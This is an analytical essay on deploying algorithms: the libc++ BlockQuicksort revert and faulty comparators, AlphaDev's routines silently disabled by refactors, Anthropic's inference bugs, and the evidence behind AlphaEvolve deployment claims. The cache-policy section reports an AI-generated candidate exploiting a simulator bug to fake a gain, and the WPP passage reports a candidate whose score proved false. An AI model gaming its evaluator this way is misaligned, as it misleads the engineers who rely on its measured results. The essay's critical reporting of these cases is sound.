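Nilay Vaish (2022), in *Modify std::sort*, promised up to 50% better performance when sorting numbers. The patch used BlockQuicksort, a variant of quicksort. Quicksort chooses one item as the pivot, moves smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, and then sorts each side in the same way. The old code jumped after every comparison with the pivot, and on random data the processor cannot predict these jumps. BlockQuicksort compares a block of 64 items with the pivot and records each result as a bit. With a pivot of 5, the first eight items on the left side might give:

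| Item | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs on the right? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The program marks misplaced items on the right side in the same way, then swaps the marked items in pairs. The processor no longer has to predict the result of each comparison.

Vaish's benchmarks showed a large gain on random data and losses on lists that already had some order. These are the times for 262,144 32-bit integers:

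| Arrangement | Old code (ns per item) | New code (ns per item) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.6 | 30.1 | −52% |
| Ascending | 0.93 | 1.35 | +45% |
| Descending | 1.89 | 2.38 | +25% |
| All items equal | 0.63 | 1.23 | +95% |

The percentages make the losses look worse than they are. The new code is 32.5 nanoseconds per item faster on a random list and 0.42 nanoseconds slower on an ascending one, so it saves time overall if more than about 1.3% of such lists are random and the rest are ascending. The decision therefore depended on how common each arrangement is. Vaish added weights for the different arrangements, and Dionne (2022), who called them "the missing link", then accepted the patch on 11 November. Vaish had also offered to collect data on sorting from Google's data centers. Kutenin, who had worked on the new sort, later wrote that its rollout at Google had brought a 10–15%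 improvement across the fleet, presumably in the time spent sorting, while small benchmarks had shown much larger gains.

### Comparators that break the rules

Quicksort finishes short stretches of a list with insertion sort, which moves each item left until it meets one that is not larger. Normally, the program also checks at each step that the item hasn't reached the start of the data. The new code skipped this check for every stretch except the leftmost. The item just before any other stretch is never larger than the items in it, so it should always stop them from moving further left.

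That reasoning fails if the user's comparator is faulty. C++ requires a comparator to return "no" when it compares an item with itself, but some programmers write "less than or equal to" where they need "less than". Such a comparator returns "yes" for 7 and 7. In a list of identical items, the movement then continues past the start of the list, and the program reads whatever is in memory there.

The old code had the same weakness. With a comparator that always returns "yes", it crashed on 31 items but worked on 30, because it used only guarded insertion sort on lists of up to 30 items. Tests with short lists would therefore have missed the problem, and a program that sorted only short lists could run for years without failing. Kutenin found that the new code used the unguarded version on shorter lists, so programs that had worked only because their lists were short could now fail.

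This was probably not the whole explanation. Dionne (2023, *Revert the bitset sort optimization*) first tried disabling only the unguarded insertion sort, but the fault remained. Only removing the whole patch reliably fixed it. The partitioning step also contains searches that rely on a valid comparator to stop, and the maintainers later added checks to those.

### Why the maintainers removed correct code

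Dionne removed the patch from LLVM 16 even though, under the rules of C++, the fault lay in users' programs rather than the library. An organization that shipped its own copy of libc++ had run into problems after adopting the new sort, so the maintainers knew that real programs contained faulty comparators, and the library gave users no way to detect them. While saying "I am not blessing their code," Dionne preferred to keep shipping "the same slightly broken std::sort" because programs with faulty comparators seemed to work with it.

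Kutenin objected that the removal would probably only hide the problem for people who sort shorter lists. Dionne agreed that it didn't fix the underlying problem, but there was too little time to do more for LLVM 16. The new sort stayed in the code for LLVM 17, where the maintainers planned to handle faulty comparators properly.

Their remedy was a set of assertions, checks that stop the program when an assumption is false. Dionne (2023), in *Add assertions for potential OOB reads in std::sort*, put them wherever a faulty comparator could carry a search past the end of the data. Users had to switch them on, and Dionne estimated that 99.9% had not. For those users, the patch made the compiler assume that the search would stay in bounds. According to LLVM's log of changes to the sorting code, this broke some people's code, and in May Dionne added a workaround to give them time to adapt.

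An update from January 2024, LLVM's *Categorize assertions related to strict weak ordering*, describes three levels of protection:

| Check | What it can detect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds assertions | A search that leaves the data | They miss a wrong order that stays within bounds |
| Comparing each pair both ways | A comparator that puts *a* before *b* and *b* before *a* | It can double the number of comparisons and misses other faults |
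| Testing up to 100 items of the sorted list | Wider inconsistencies among those items | It is expensive and ignores the rest of a longer list |

The last two run only in a debugging mode. Full checking is too slow because the rules also apply to groups of three items, and a list of 1,000 items contains 166 million such groups.

The review included months of argument about speed, but the fault came from a property the benchmarks did not measure. Dionne wrote afterwards that the change in behavior was arguably unplanned, and that if it had been planned, it could have been mentioned during the review.

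### Hyrum's law and Google's migration

Google had prepared its own programs for the new sort much more thoroughly. In *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, Kutenin describes how the company first had to deal with Hyrum's law, named after the engineer Hyrum Wright. According to this law, once software has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody," regardless of what its makers promised.

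C++'s standard sort function does not guarantee the order of tied items. If a program sorts Ann and Bob by age and both are 30, either may come first. But a given version of the library usually produces the same order every time, so people come to rely on that order without knowing it. Many of Google's tests compared a program's output with a saved copy, and these failed if two tied items changed places, even though both orders were correct.

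To find tests that depended on the order of tied elements, the engineers shuffled each list before sorting it. If a test depends on the order of one tied pair, a shuffle puts the pair in the expected order half the time. Such a test has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten runs in a row, so about two of 2,000 would go undetected after ten runs. Google ran all its tests dozens of times. The engineers found a couple of thousand of these tests and took about a year to fix them all.

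Production systems were harder to change than tests. If two services sort the same data and compare checksums, the checksums can differ while only one service has the new sort. In a couple of places, Google kept the old sort available so that teams could switch later. Some teams moved to a function that preserves the order of ties but takes 10–15% longer to sort.

The work also exposed several hundred bugs, some critical. Kutenin told Dionne that shuffling had caught most of Google's out-of-bounds errors, but Dionne doubted it would help with this fault. Other organizations that used libc++ had not spent a year shuffling their lists, so Google's success with the new sort was weak evidence that their code would work with it.

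### Why AlphaDev's routines were largely spared

AlphaDev's routines reached users before BlockQuicksort did, and there is no sign that they caused similar trouble. The main reason is that a routine for three items, for example, reads and writes the same three positions whatever the comparator returns, so it has no search that could run past the end of the data.

The maintainers had also limited the routines to plain numbers and a few of the library's own comparators. They did this for speed, but it also kept faulty comparators away from the new code. It removed most of the danger from Hyrum's law too, since swapping two equal integers has no visible effect. Floating-point numbers are a small exception, because computers store zero and negative zero differently but treat them as equal. AlphaDev's conditional swap exchanges equal items, so a program that prints the sorted list could show the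 two zeros in a different order.

A more serious exception is NaN ("not a number"), the result of a calculation such as 0/0. Every less-than comparison with NaN returns "no", which breaks the consistency that sorting needs. AlphaDev's three-element step can lose an item if the third is less than the second, but the conditional swap before it always arranges the pair so that this comparison returns "no", even if one of them is NaN. Working through the five-item routine gives the same result for each of its three steps. A list with NaNs may come out in the wrong order, but these routines keep every item.

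### How a cleanup switched AlphaDev's code off

The removal of BlockQuicksort from LLVM 16 did not affect AlphaDev's routines, but a less visible problem later did. The library checks the comparator's type to decide whether to use branchless code. In C++, a comparator and a reference to it have different types, and the check accepted only references.

On 1 February 2023, Nikolas Klauser reorganized the sorting code in *Forward ranges::sort to instantiations in the dylib*. In one place, the new version passed the comparator itself to the check, so the check failed and the library silently fell back on partitioning with jumps. Kutenin (2024) identified this mistake 20 months later.

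Kutenin discussed only the partitioning, but the same check controls AlphaDev's routines, and a second cleanup affected both. Klauser simplified the library's comparators in *Refactor __less*, dated 6 June 2023, the day before *Nature* published the AlphaDev paper. After this change, the compiled functions that sort ordinary numbers in ascending order passed a comparator instead of a reference, so both BlockQuicksort and AlphaDev's short sorts failed the check. None of the developers seems to have mentioned the effect on AlphaDev's routines, but it follows directly from the code.

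Timings that Dionne had posted that spring in the review of the assertions fit this account. Sorting four integers took about 0.9 nanoseconds per item in random, ascending or descending order, as expected from code without jumps. Sorting pairs of integers, which never qualified for AlphaDev's routines, took 4.7 nanoseconds in random order and 1.1 in ascending order. So the branchless routines were apparently still running for ordinary numbers shortly before the June change.

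The table shows what the library did with AlphaDev's routines when it sorted numbers in ascending order, the most common case.

| Date | Change to the main branch | AlphaDev's short sorts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The maintainers merge AlphaDev's patch | On |
| 6 June 2023 | Klauser simplifies the comparators | Off |
| 27 August 2024 | Klauser simplifies the sort function | On |
| 20 September 2024 | Dionne reverts that change | Off |
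| 30 October 2024 | Klauser restores it | On |

LLVM 17, 18 and 19 were branched from main during the first "off" period. Programs that used those versions still got AlphaDev's short sorts for descending order with the library's own comparator, but not for ascending order. The programs sorted correctly and passed every test, because AlphaDev's patch did not include a speed test. Google also missed the loss of branchless partitioning, "by accident", as Kutenin put it.

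This weakens the argument that code must be good if it survives in a public repository for a year. That argument assumes that people would have noticed and removed bad code. AlphaDev's routines were in libc++ for 15 months, but the most common kind of sort didn't run them during that time, so their survival was no evidence that they were good for that use.

### A revert that undid a repair

The repair was also accidental. *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Klauser, 2024) was meant to merge duplicate functions and replace the library's special check with a more general one that accepts both a comparator and a reference to it. Dionne approved the patch on 22 August as a cleanup "without meaningful functionality change". Neither Klauser nor Dionne seems to have realized that the patch would switch the branchless code back on.

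Three weeks after the merge, Christopher Di Bella reported that sorting lists of 300 items or fewer had become about 20% slower. Alexander Kornienko, a Google engineer, put the slowdown at 5% to 25%, depending on the platform. Sorting was 1.3 to 2 times as fast for lists of more than 5,000 items, but the affected program sorted shorter lists. Klauser wanted to fix the problem without reverting, because the results were still correct and earlier reports of this kind had been hard to pin down. Then a developer with the username eaeltsin wrote that the uncertainty was blocking their internal releases, and Dionne reverted the patch the same day.

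A month later, Kutenin explained that the patch was correct and had fixed an old fault. The slowdown was real for lists of 200 to 300 decimal numbers, which are harder to sort without branches, but not for integers. Dionne suggested using the branchless code for decimal numbers only above a certain length. Kutenin preferred to restore the patch first and adjust it later, partly because small benchmarks keep all their data in fast memory and can mislead. Google's biggest users of decimal sorting also had long lists. Klauser restored the patch after 40 days, saying it was desirable overall.

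The revert was a reasonable precaution, but it is not evidence that the algorithm was bad. It removed correct code that helped some users and hurt others, and the users who were hurt were the first to complain. They had measured the whole patch, and nobody published separate timings for its parts, so the slowdown could have come from the partitioning, the short sorts or the choice of pivot. Quicksort sorts three items when it chooses a pivot, and after the rewrite it appears to use AlphaDev's routine for that too.

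Klauser's rewrite kept AlphaDev's sequence of comparisons and copies but added a return value meant to report whether any items moved. The three-element step returns "yes" even for (1, 2, 3), which it leaves unchanged, because the new line returns "yes" when the first comparison (3 < 1) is false. The sort function ignores this value, so it still sorts correctly, but other code that relied on the value could do unnecessary work.

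In June 2025, LLVM's sorting code still used the three-element step for lists of three and five numbers, with the same return value. A separate project's copy of a related file from August 2026 also selects the branchless code, though the copy may be older than that.

### AlphaDev's hash function

AlphaDev's other widely used discovery is part of a hash function in Abseil, Google's open-source C++ library. A hash function turns a key, such as a name, into a number that determines where a table stores the key's entry. Google DeepMind announced in June 2023 that AlphaDev had made the function 30% faster for keys of 9 to 16 bytes and that Abseil had released the new version.

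A poor hash function is less dangerous than a faulty sort. As long as it gives the same number for the same key while the program runs, the table finds the right entry, and a bad choice of numbers only makes it slower. Abseil's hash values can also change from one run of a program to the next, which guards against Hyrum's law. Users can't safely store the values or rely on a particular one, so the developers can replace the function without a migration like Google's for sorting. Because replacement is easier, it may attract little notice, which makes adoption less informative. Nobody appears to have published how long AlphaDev's version stayed in use.

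### Wrong answers that looked plausible

The only harm from the switched-off routines was lost speed. Faults can also give users wrong answers for weeks before engineers find them, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes. None of those three faults came from an algorithm discovered by AI, but they occurred in the kind of system for which AI now writes kernels.

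The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. The second fault was a faulty setting on TPU servers that sometimes gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an answer to a question in English might contain a few Thai or Chinese characters.

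The third involved a bug in the compiler for TPUs. A language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a score, and the program chooses among those with the highest scores. Anthropic's models calculated the scores in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. In the 16-bit format, scores of 20.02 and 20.05 both round to 20, while in 32 bits the second is higher. Different parts of the program could therefore rank different words as the most likely, and the program sometimes excluded the most likely word from its choices.

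Anthropic noticed dropped words in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the affected code and, believing they had fixed the cause, removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a second error, in a fast approximate method for finding the highest scores. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The error could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

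Anthropic tests its models before each release and sends changes to a small group of users first, but these precautions did not catch the faults. Anthropic said one reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Another may be that a rare fault lowers a test score by less than the score varies by chance. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers, or 8,000 in every million. The expected score falls by 0.64 percentage points, but the score's standard error is 1.3 points, so the test would almost certainly miss the fault.

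An AI-written kernel with a similar fault could stay in production just as long. A single comparison with the old kernel before deployment might miss the fault, so engineers would have to repeat the comparison on live requests. They would also have to check the scores, because the finished text can read well even when they are wrong.

### No withdrawal on public record

No company or open-source project appears to have publicly withdrawn an AI-discovered algorithm because it proved faulty after deployment. Among the closest cases, the AlphaDev routines went out of use because people changed the code around them. Sakana AI retracted speedup claims for kernels, but it had presented those kernels as research results. Google reverted about 0.3% of the edits from its ECO system, but those edits removed familiar kinds of waste rather than introducing new algorithms.

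This clean record would be stronger evidence if there were more cases. If companies had adopted 20 such algorithms and withdrawn none, the 95% upper bound on the share eventually withdrawn would still be 14%. Some withdrawals may also go unreported, because a company can quietly replace a disappointing scheduling rule or kernel with a newer one during ordinary maintenance. If outsiders heard about only one withdrawal in three, the bound would rise to 42%.

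## What companies report about their own deployments

Since 2025, most claims that an AI-discovered algorithm is in use have relied on a statement by the company that uses it or sells the system that found it. Google has published the two largest collections of such claims. Google DeepMind's May 2026 update on AlphaEvolve lists results from Google's infrastructure, science and business customers. In July, Google Cloud opened the system to all its customers, and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) added statements from 16 companies and research institutions.

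Both collections mix algorithms that run in production with results from simulations and early tests. The table sorts the main claims by the evidence behind them. A claim counts as having a published measurement if someone has released before-and-after figures for a defined quantity.

| Status | Claim | Who measured it | Baseline | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed, with a published measurement | 30% fewer variant-detection errors in DNA sequencing | Google or PacBio, which makes the machines; PacBio published a different figure | Apparently the previous version of the software | Partly, because the new training method is open source |
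| Deployed, without one | 20% lower write amplification in Spanner, Google's database | Google | Not stated | No |
| Deployed, without one | A circuit in Google's next-generation TPUs | Google, which gives no figure | Not stated | No |
| Tested in simulation | Better cache replacement policies | Google and the University of California, Berkeley | The best earlier policy | Partly, because the simulator and the test data are public |
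| Tested in simulation | Workable power-grid solutions in over 88% of cases instead of 14% | Google | The same neural network before the change | No |
| Tested on existing programs | Software nearly 9% smaller | Google | LLVM's standard rule | Partly, because the new rule is public but most of the test programs are not |
| Reported by a customer | Training speed doubled at Klarna, a payments company | Klarna | Its existing training code | No |
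| Reported by a customer, deployed | 10.4% better routing in an FM Logistic warehouse | FM Logistic | Its own earlier algorithm | No |

### Spanner and the TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve refined the heuristics for compaction in Spanner, which stores new data in small sorted files and later merges them into larger ones. Each merge writes old data to disk again. If an application saves 1 gigabyte and the database writes 10, the write amplification is 10, and a 20% reduction brings it to 8.

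The easiest way to reduce write amplification is to merge files less often, but then a read may have to search more files, and outdated copies of the data take up space for longer. A 20% reduction is therefore a clear gain only if reading and storage did not get worse, and Google gives no figures for either. It also doesn't state which databases it measured, or whether the 20% comes from live use. A large slowdown would have annoyed Spanner's paying customers, so a serious hidden drawback is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

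Even less is public about the circuit. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said the design was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. Google has not published how much area, power or time it saves. It is also unclear whether this is the circuit in the 2025 white paper, for which synthesis tools made the same saving independently at a later stage.

### Cache policies that exist only in a simulator

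When a processor's cache, a small, fast memory, is full, a replacement policy decides which data to remove. Google DeepMind's update includes cache replacement policies among AlphaEvolve's results. This claim almost certainly comes from *ArchAgent*, by Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), who tested the policies only in ChampSim, a public processor simulator. The paper contains nearly the same sentence as the update about replacing months of human effort with two days. A reader could easily assume that Google uses the policies, because the update lists them under "Improving AI infrastructure", right after a sentence about TPU design.

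AlphaEvolve rewrote the policy's code, and the simulator measured how many instructions the processor completed per cycle. The test data were public recordings of 11 Google workloads. The table shows the gains over the simple policy of removing the data that has gone unused the longest. It gives results with and without prefetching, which means loading data before a program requests it.

| Policy | Length of search | Gain without prefetching | Gain with prefetching |
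|---|---|---|---|
| SHiP, the best earlier policy on these workloads | – | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| AlphaEvolve, one run | 4 days | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| AlphaEvolve, another run | 2 days | 6.1% | 8.2% |

The paper's headline gain of 5.3% is the difference between 8.2% and 2.9%. Without prefetching, the same policy led by 3.1 points. The other run took twice as long and led by 2.5 points with prefetching, and a search on an older set of benchmark programs took 18 days to gain 0.9%. Google DeepMind's figure of "two days" is for the fastest and most successful of these searches.

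Gupta and colleagues chose a fair baseline. Mockingjay, the best earlier policy on the older benchmark, was 9.5% slower than the simple policy on Google's workloads. If they had compared AlphaEvolve's policy with Mockingjay instead, they could have reported a gain of almost 18 points.

But they used the same 11 workloads for the search and the final test, which differed only in running longer. *MOSAIC* (2026), another study of AI search for cache policies, tested candidates on workloads absent from the search. It found that the candidates increasingly resembled well-known human policies, a failure that the search scores did not reveal on their own. The simulator also ignores most hardware requirements. *CacheFit* (2026) describes a search that also estimates each policy's delay, chip area and power, and rejects any policy that exceeds a limit, even if it speeds up the simulated processor.

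One of AlphaEvolve's early candidates exploited a bug in the ChampSim simulator and seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%. When data being written skipped the cache, the simulator lost it, which saved a lot of memory traffic. ChampSim has a check against this, but the compiler removes it when engineers build the simulator to run fast. Gupta and colleagues caught the error. A real chip with this behavior would destroy its users' data, so a gain in simulation doesn't show that a design is ready to deploy.

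### A power grid without an operator

The power-grid claim concerns a standard problem called AC optimal power flow. The task is to choose each power plant's output so that the grid meets demand at the lowest cost, without overloading a line or letting voltages leave their permitted range. Google had trained a neural network to propose solutions quickly, but only 14% were feasible, meaning that they respected all the limits. The rest would need repair by a slower method. AlphaEvolve's changes raised the feasible share to over 88%.

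A feasible solution can still be expensive, and Google published no cost figures. It also did not name a grid operator. Kohli and Vahdat write in a shorter companion post, *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*, that AlphaEvolve showed its potential for power grids "in simulations", a phrase missing from Google DeepMind's longer account.

### What customers disclose

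PacBio's sequencing machines read the same DNA molecule several times, and a program called DeepConsensus combines the readings. In its own account, PacBio's *Improving HiFi sequencing accuracy with Google DeepConsensus and AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company reports that the share of reads with a quality of at least Q30 rose from 47.9% to 53.2%. A quality of *Q* corresponds to an error probability of

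*p* = 10<sup>−*Q*/10</sup>

so Q30 means one error in 1,000 DNA letters. PacBio's account doesn't mention Google's figure of 30% fewer errors in detecting variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference. The two figures can both be true, since programs detect a variant by combining many reads, but neither can be derived from the other.

By PacBio's account, much of the idea behind the improvement predated AlphaEvolve. Google's researchers had once tried to make the training method compare only nearby parts of two sequences. Early experiments showed no gain, so they dropped the idea but left some of the code in place. AlphaEvolve found this code and tuned it until it helped, and the researchers then extended it with AlphaEvolve and Gemini.

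Technology Networks' *PacBio Expands HiFi Sequencing With AI Advances* reports that the updated software now ships worldwide with new chemistry, after a trial of over 1,400 runs at 20 sites. The trial compared the new chemistry with the old, so it is not evidence for the algorithm. Isolating the algorithm's effect would require processing the same raw data with both versions of the software.

FM Logistic's algorithm decides which orders a warehouse worker should collect on one tour. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria (2026) report in *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* that it is in production at a site in Poland. The evaluator tested candidate algorithms on 60 recorded tours, a little over an hour of work. It measured the distance per item and penalized candidates that overloaded a forklift, assigned a box twice or took too long to compute. According to Trans.INFO's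 *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve ‘global first’*, the company tested each change in a simulation of the warehouse.

None of these accounts makes clear whether the 10.4% was measured in the simulation or in the warehouse, and none mentions a held-out test. The saving of 15,000 kilometers a year must be a projection, because FM Logistic (2026) dates the new algorithm to early 2026 and Google published the figure that March.

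The recorded hour was also probably much busier than average. If 15,000 kilometers is 10.4% of the total, workers used to travel about 144,000 kilometers a year. The site runs around the clock, so at the recorded hour's rate of 60 tours, they would have made about 525,000 tours a year, averaging only 275 meters each. That is very short for a tour with dozens of stops in a building the size of eight football fields. An algorithm that groups orders has more orders to choose from in a busy hour, so the gain could be smaller at quiet times.

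Klarna discloses less. It reports that AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, doubled the speed of one of Klarna's largest training programs and improved the model's quality. Google Cloud's *Rex Lin*, a profile of the project's leader, adds that the new code met the company's "production determinism constraints", which presumably means repeating a training run must give the same result. Neither company says whether the new code has replaced the old.

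Klarna tested 6,000 candidates in three weeks, or about one every five minutes, so it must have used short training runs or tested many candidates at once. Short runs are enough to measure speed, and chance can't explain a doubling of speed. They are less reliable for judging a model's final quality, and Klarna doesn't say how much quality improved. If the gain was small, it could have come from luck in picking the best of so many candidates.

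The advertising company WPP published much fuller results in its *AlphaEvolve Pod*. AlphaEvolve produced three new versions of a model that predicts how well a campaign will do. On real data, the original was right 72% of the time, two of the new versions about 77%, and the third 58%. WPP's caption describes all three as better than the original, but its table shows the third doing worse on five of six datasets. WPP also describes a candidate whose high score proved false when a person read the code and found that the program had not switched off some calculations that belong only in training. Google's summary gives WPP's result as a 10% gain in accuracy and omits these details.

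### How claims grow when others repeat them

Kinaxis, which makes planning software, told Google that forecasts had improved by more than 22% and running time had fallen by over 90% "in early testing" and "on benchmark datasets". InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* repeated both numbers without either qualification.

The claim about smaller software changed more. In May, Google DeepMind wrote that AlphaEvolve had "provided insights for" compiler strategies that made software nearly 9% smaller. In July, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius credited AlphaEvolve with the reduction itself, in a passage about Google's own infrastructure. InfoQ shortened this to a 9% cut in "storage footprint", which sounds as if Google needed fewer disks. The figure matches the 8.79% reduction Chen and colleagues measured for an inlining rule, which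 Google has not reported adopting.

InfoQ warned that all the performance figures came from Google or its customers and that no independent benchmarks existed. Someone who finds the same number in three places may still mistake a single measurement for three confirmations.

### The missing denominator

Google's collections contain successes and a few promising first experiments, but no failures. Sixteen organizations gave statements in July, but Google hasn't published how many tried AlphaEvolve during the early-access program. If 20 did, a new customer could expect a good result, but if 400 did, the 16 would be only 4% of them. Google also hasn't disclosed how many of its own systems it tried to improve, or how many of the resulting algorithms its engineers rejected. Klarna's 6,000 candidates can't be used to estimate how often projects fail, because they all belong to one successful project.

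The papers behind the claims show how much a summary can leave out. Chen and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on five compiler problems:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Making programs smaller | 8.79% better than LLVM's standard rule |
| Making programs faster | 0.61% better than LLVM's rule, after two searches from scratch had failed to beat it |
| Assigning values to a processor's fastest storage | 0.15% worse than the human rule |
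| Choosing among equivalent versions of an AI program | 7% better than human rules |
| Dividing an AI program among several chips | About as good as the top entries in a contest |

Google DeepMind's May update includes only the first.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. It matched the best known result in most of them and improved on it in several. They also report the problems where it fell short, and acknowledge that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. For one problem, they ran the search 170 times to see how computing power affected the speed of the search. A mathematician can use this record to judge whether AlphaEvolve is worth trying on a similar problem.

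Georgiev and colleagues chose problems that suited AlphaEvolve, so their record is weak evidence of how often it would succeed in a data center. Mathematicians can also be open more easily than companies, because anyone can check a mathematical construction and reporting a failed attempt reveals no trade secrets.

### The case for trusting the companies

There are some good reasons to trust what companies report about their own deployments. A company bears the losses from its own mistakes, which makes its adoption of an algorithm a credible signal. PacBio also risks being contradicted by its customers, since laboratories that buy its machines can test them on DNA whose sequence is already known.

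Companies also have the best data. Only Google can observe how Spanner behaves under its real load. A university's test on synthetic data could easily be less accurate than Google's unpublished measurement. AlphaEvolve's customers, who score the candidate algorithms themselves, also know their own data best.

Companies also have commercial and legal reasons for secrecy. Competitors could use records of a database's traffic to see which products are growing, and Klarna trains its models on billions of payment events that it could hardly publish.

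However, the customers' statements are not fully independent of Google. A Google product manager co-wrote the account of FM Logistic's project, and WPP names Google staff among its collaborators. Google also published most of the statements to promote a product.

The need to protect workloads doesn't explain every omission either. Google could reveal how many projects it had attempted, which baseline it used for Spanner, and whether a figure came from live use, without exposing anyone's data. Meta was more open in its paper on *KernelEvolve*, though outsiders can't check its later claim, in an April 2026 post, of 60% higher throughput for one of its ad models. The paper included the input shapes on which the AI-written kernels were slower than PyTorch, which Meta could publish without releasing its ad models.
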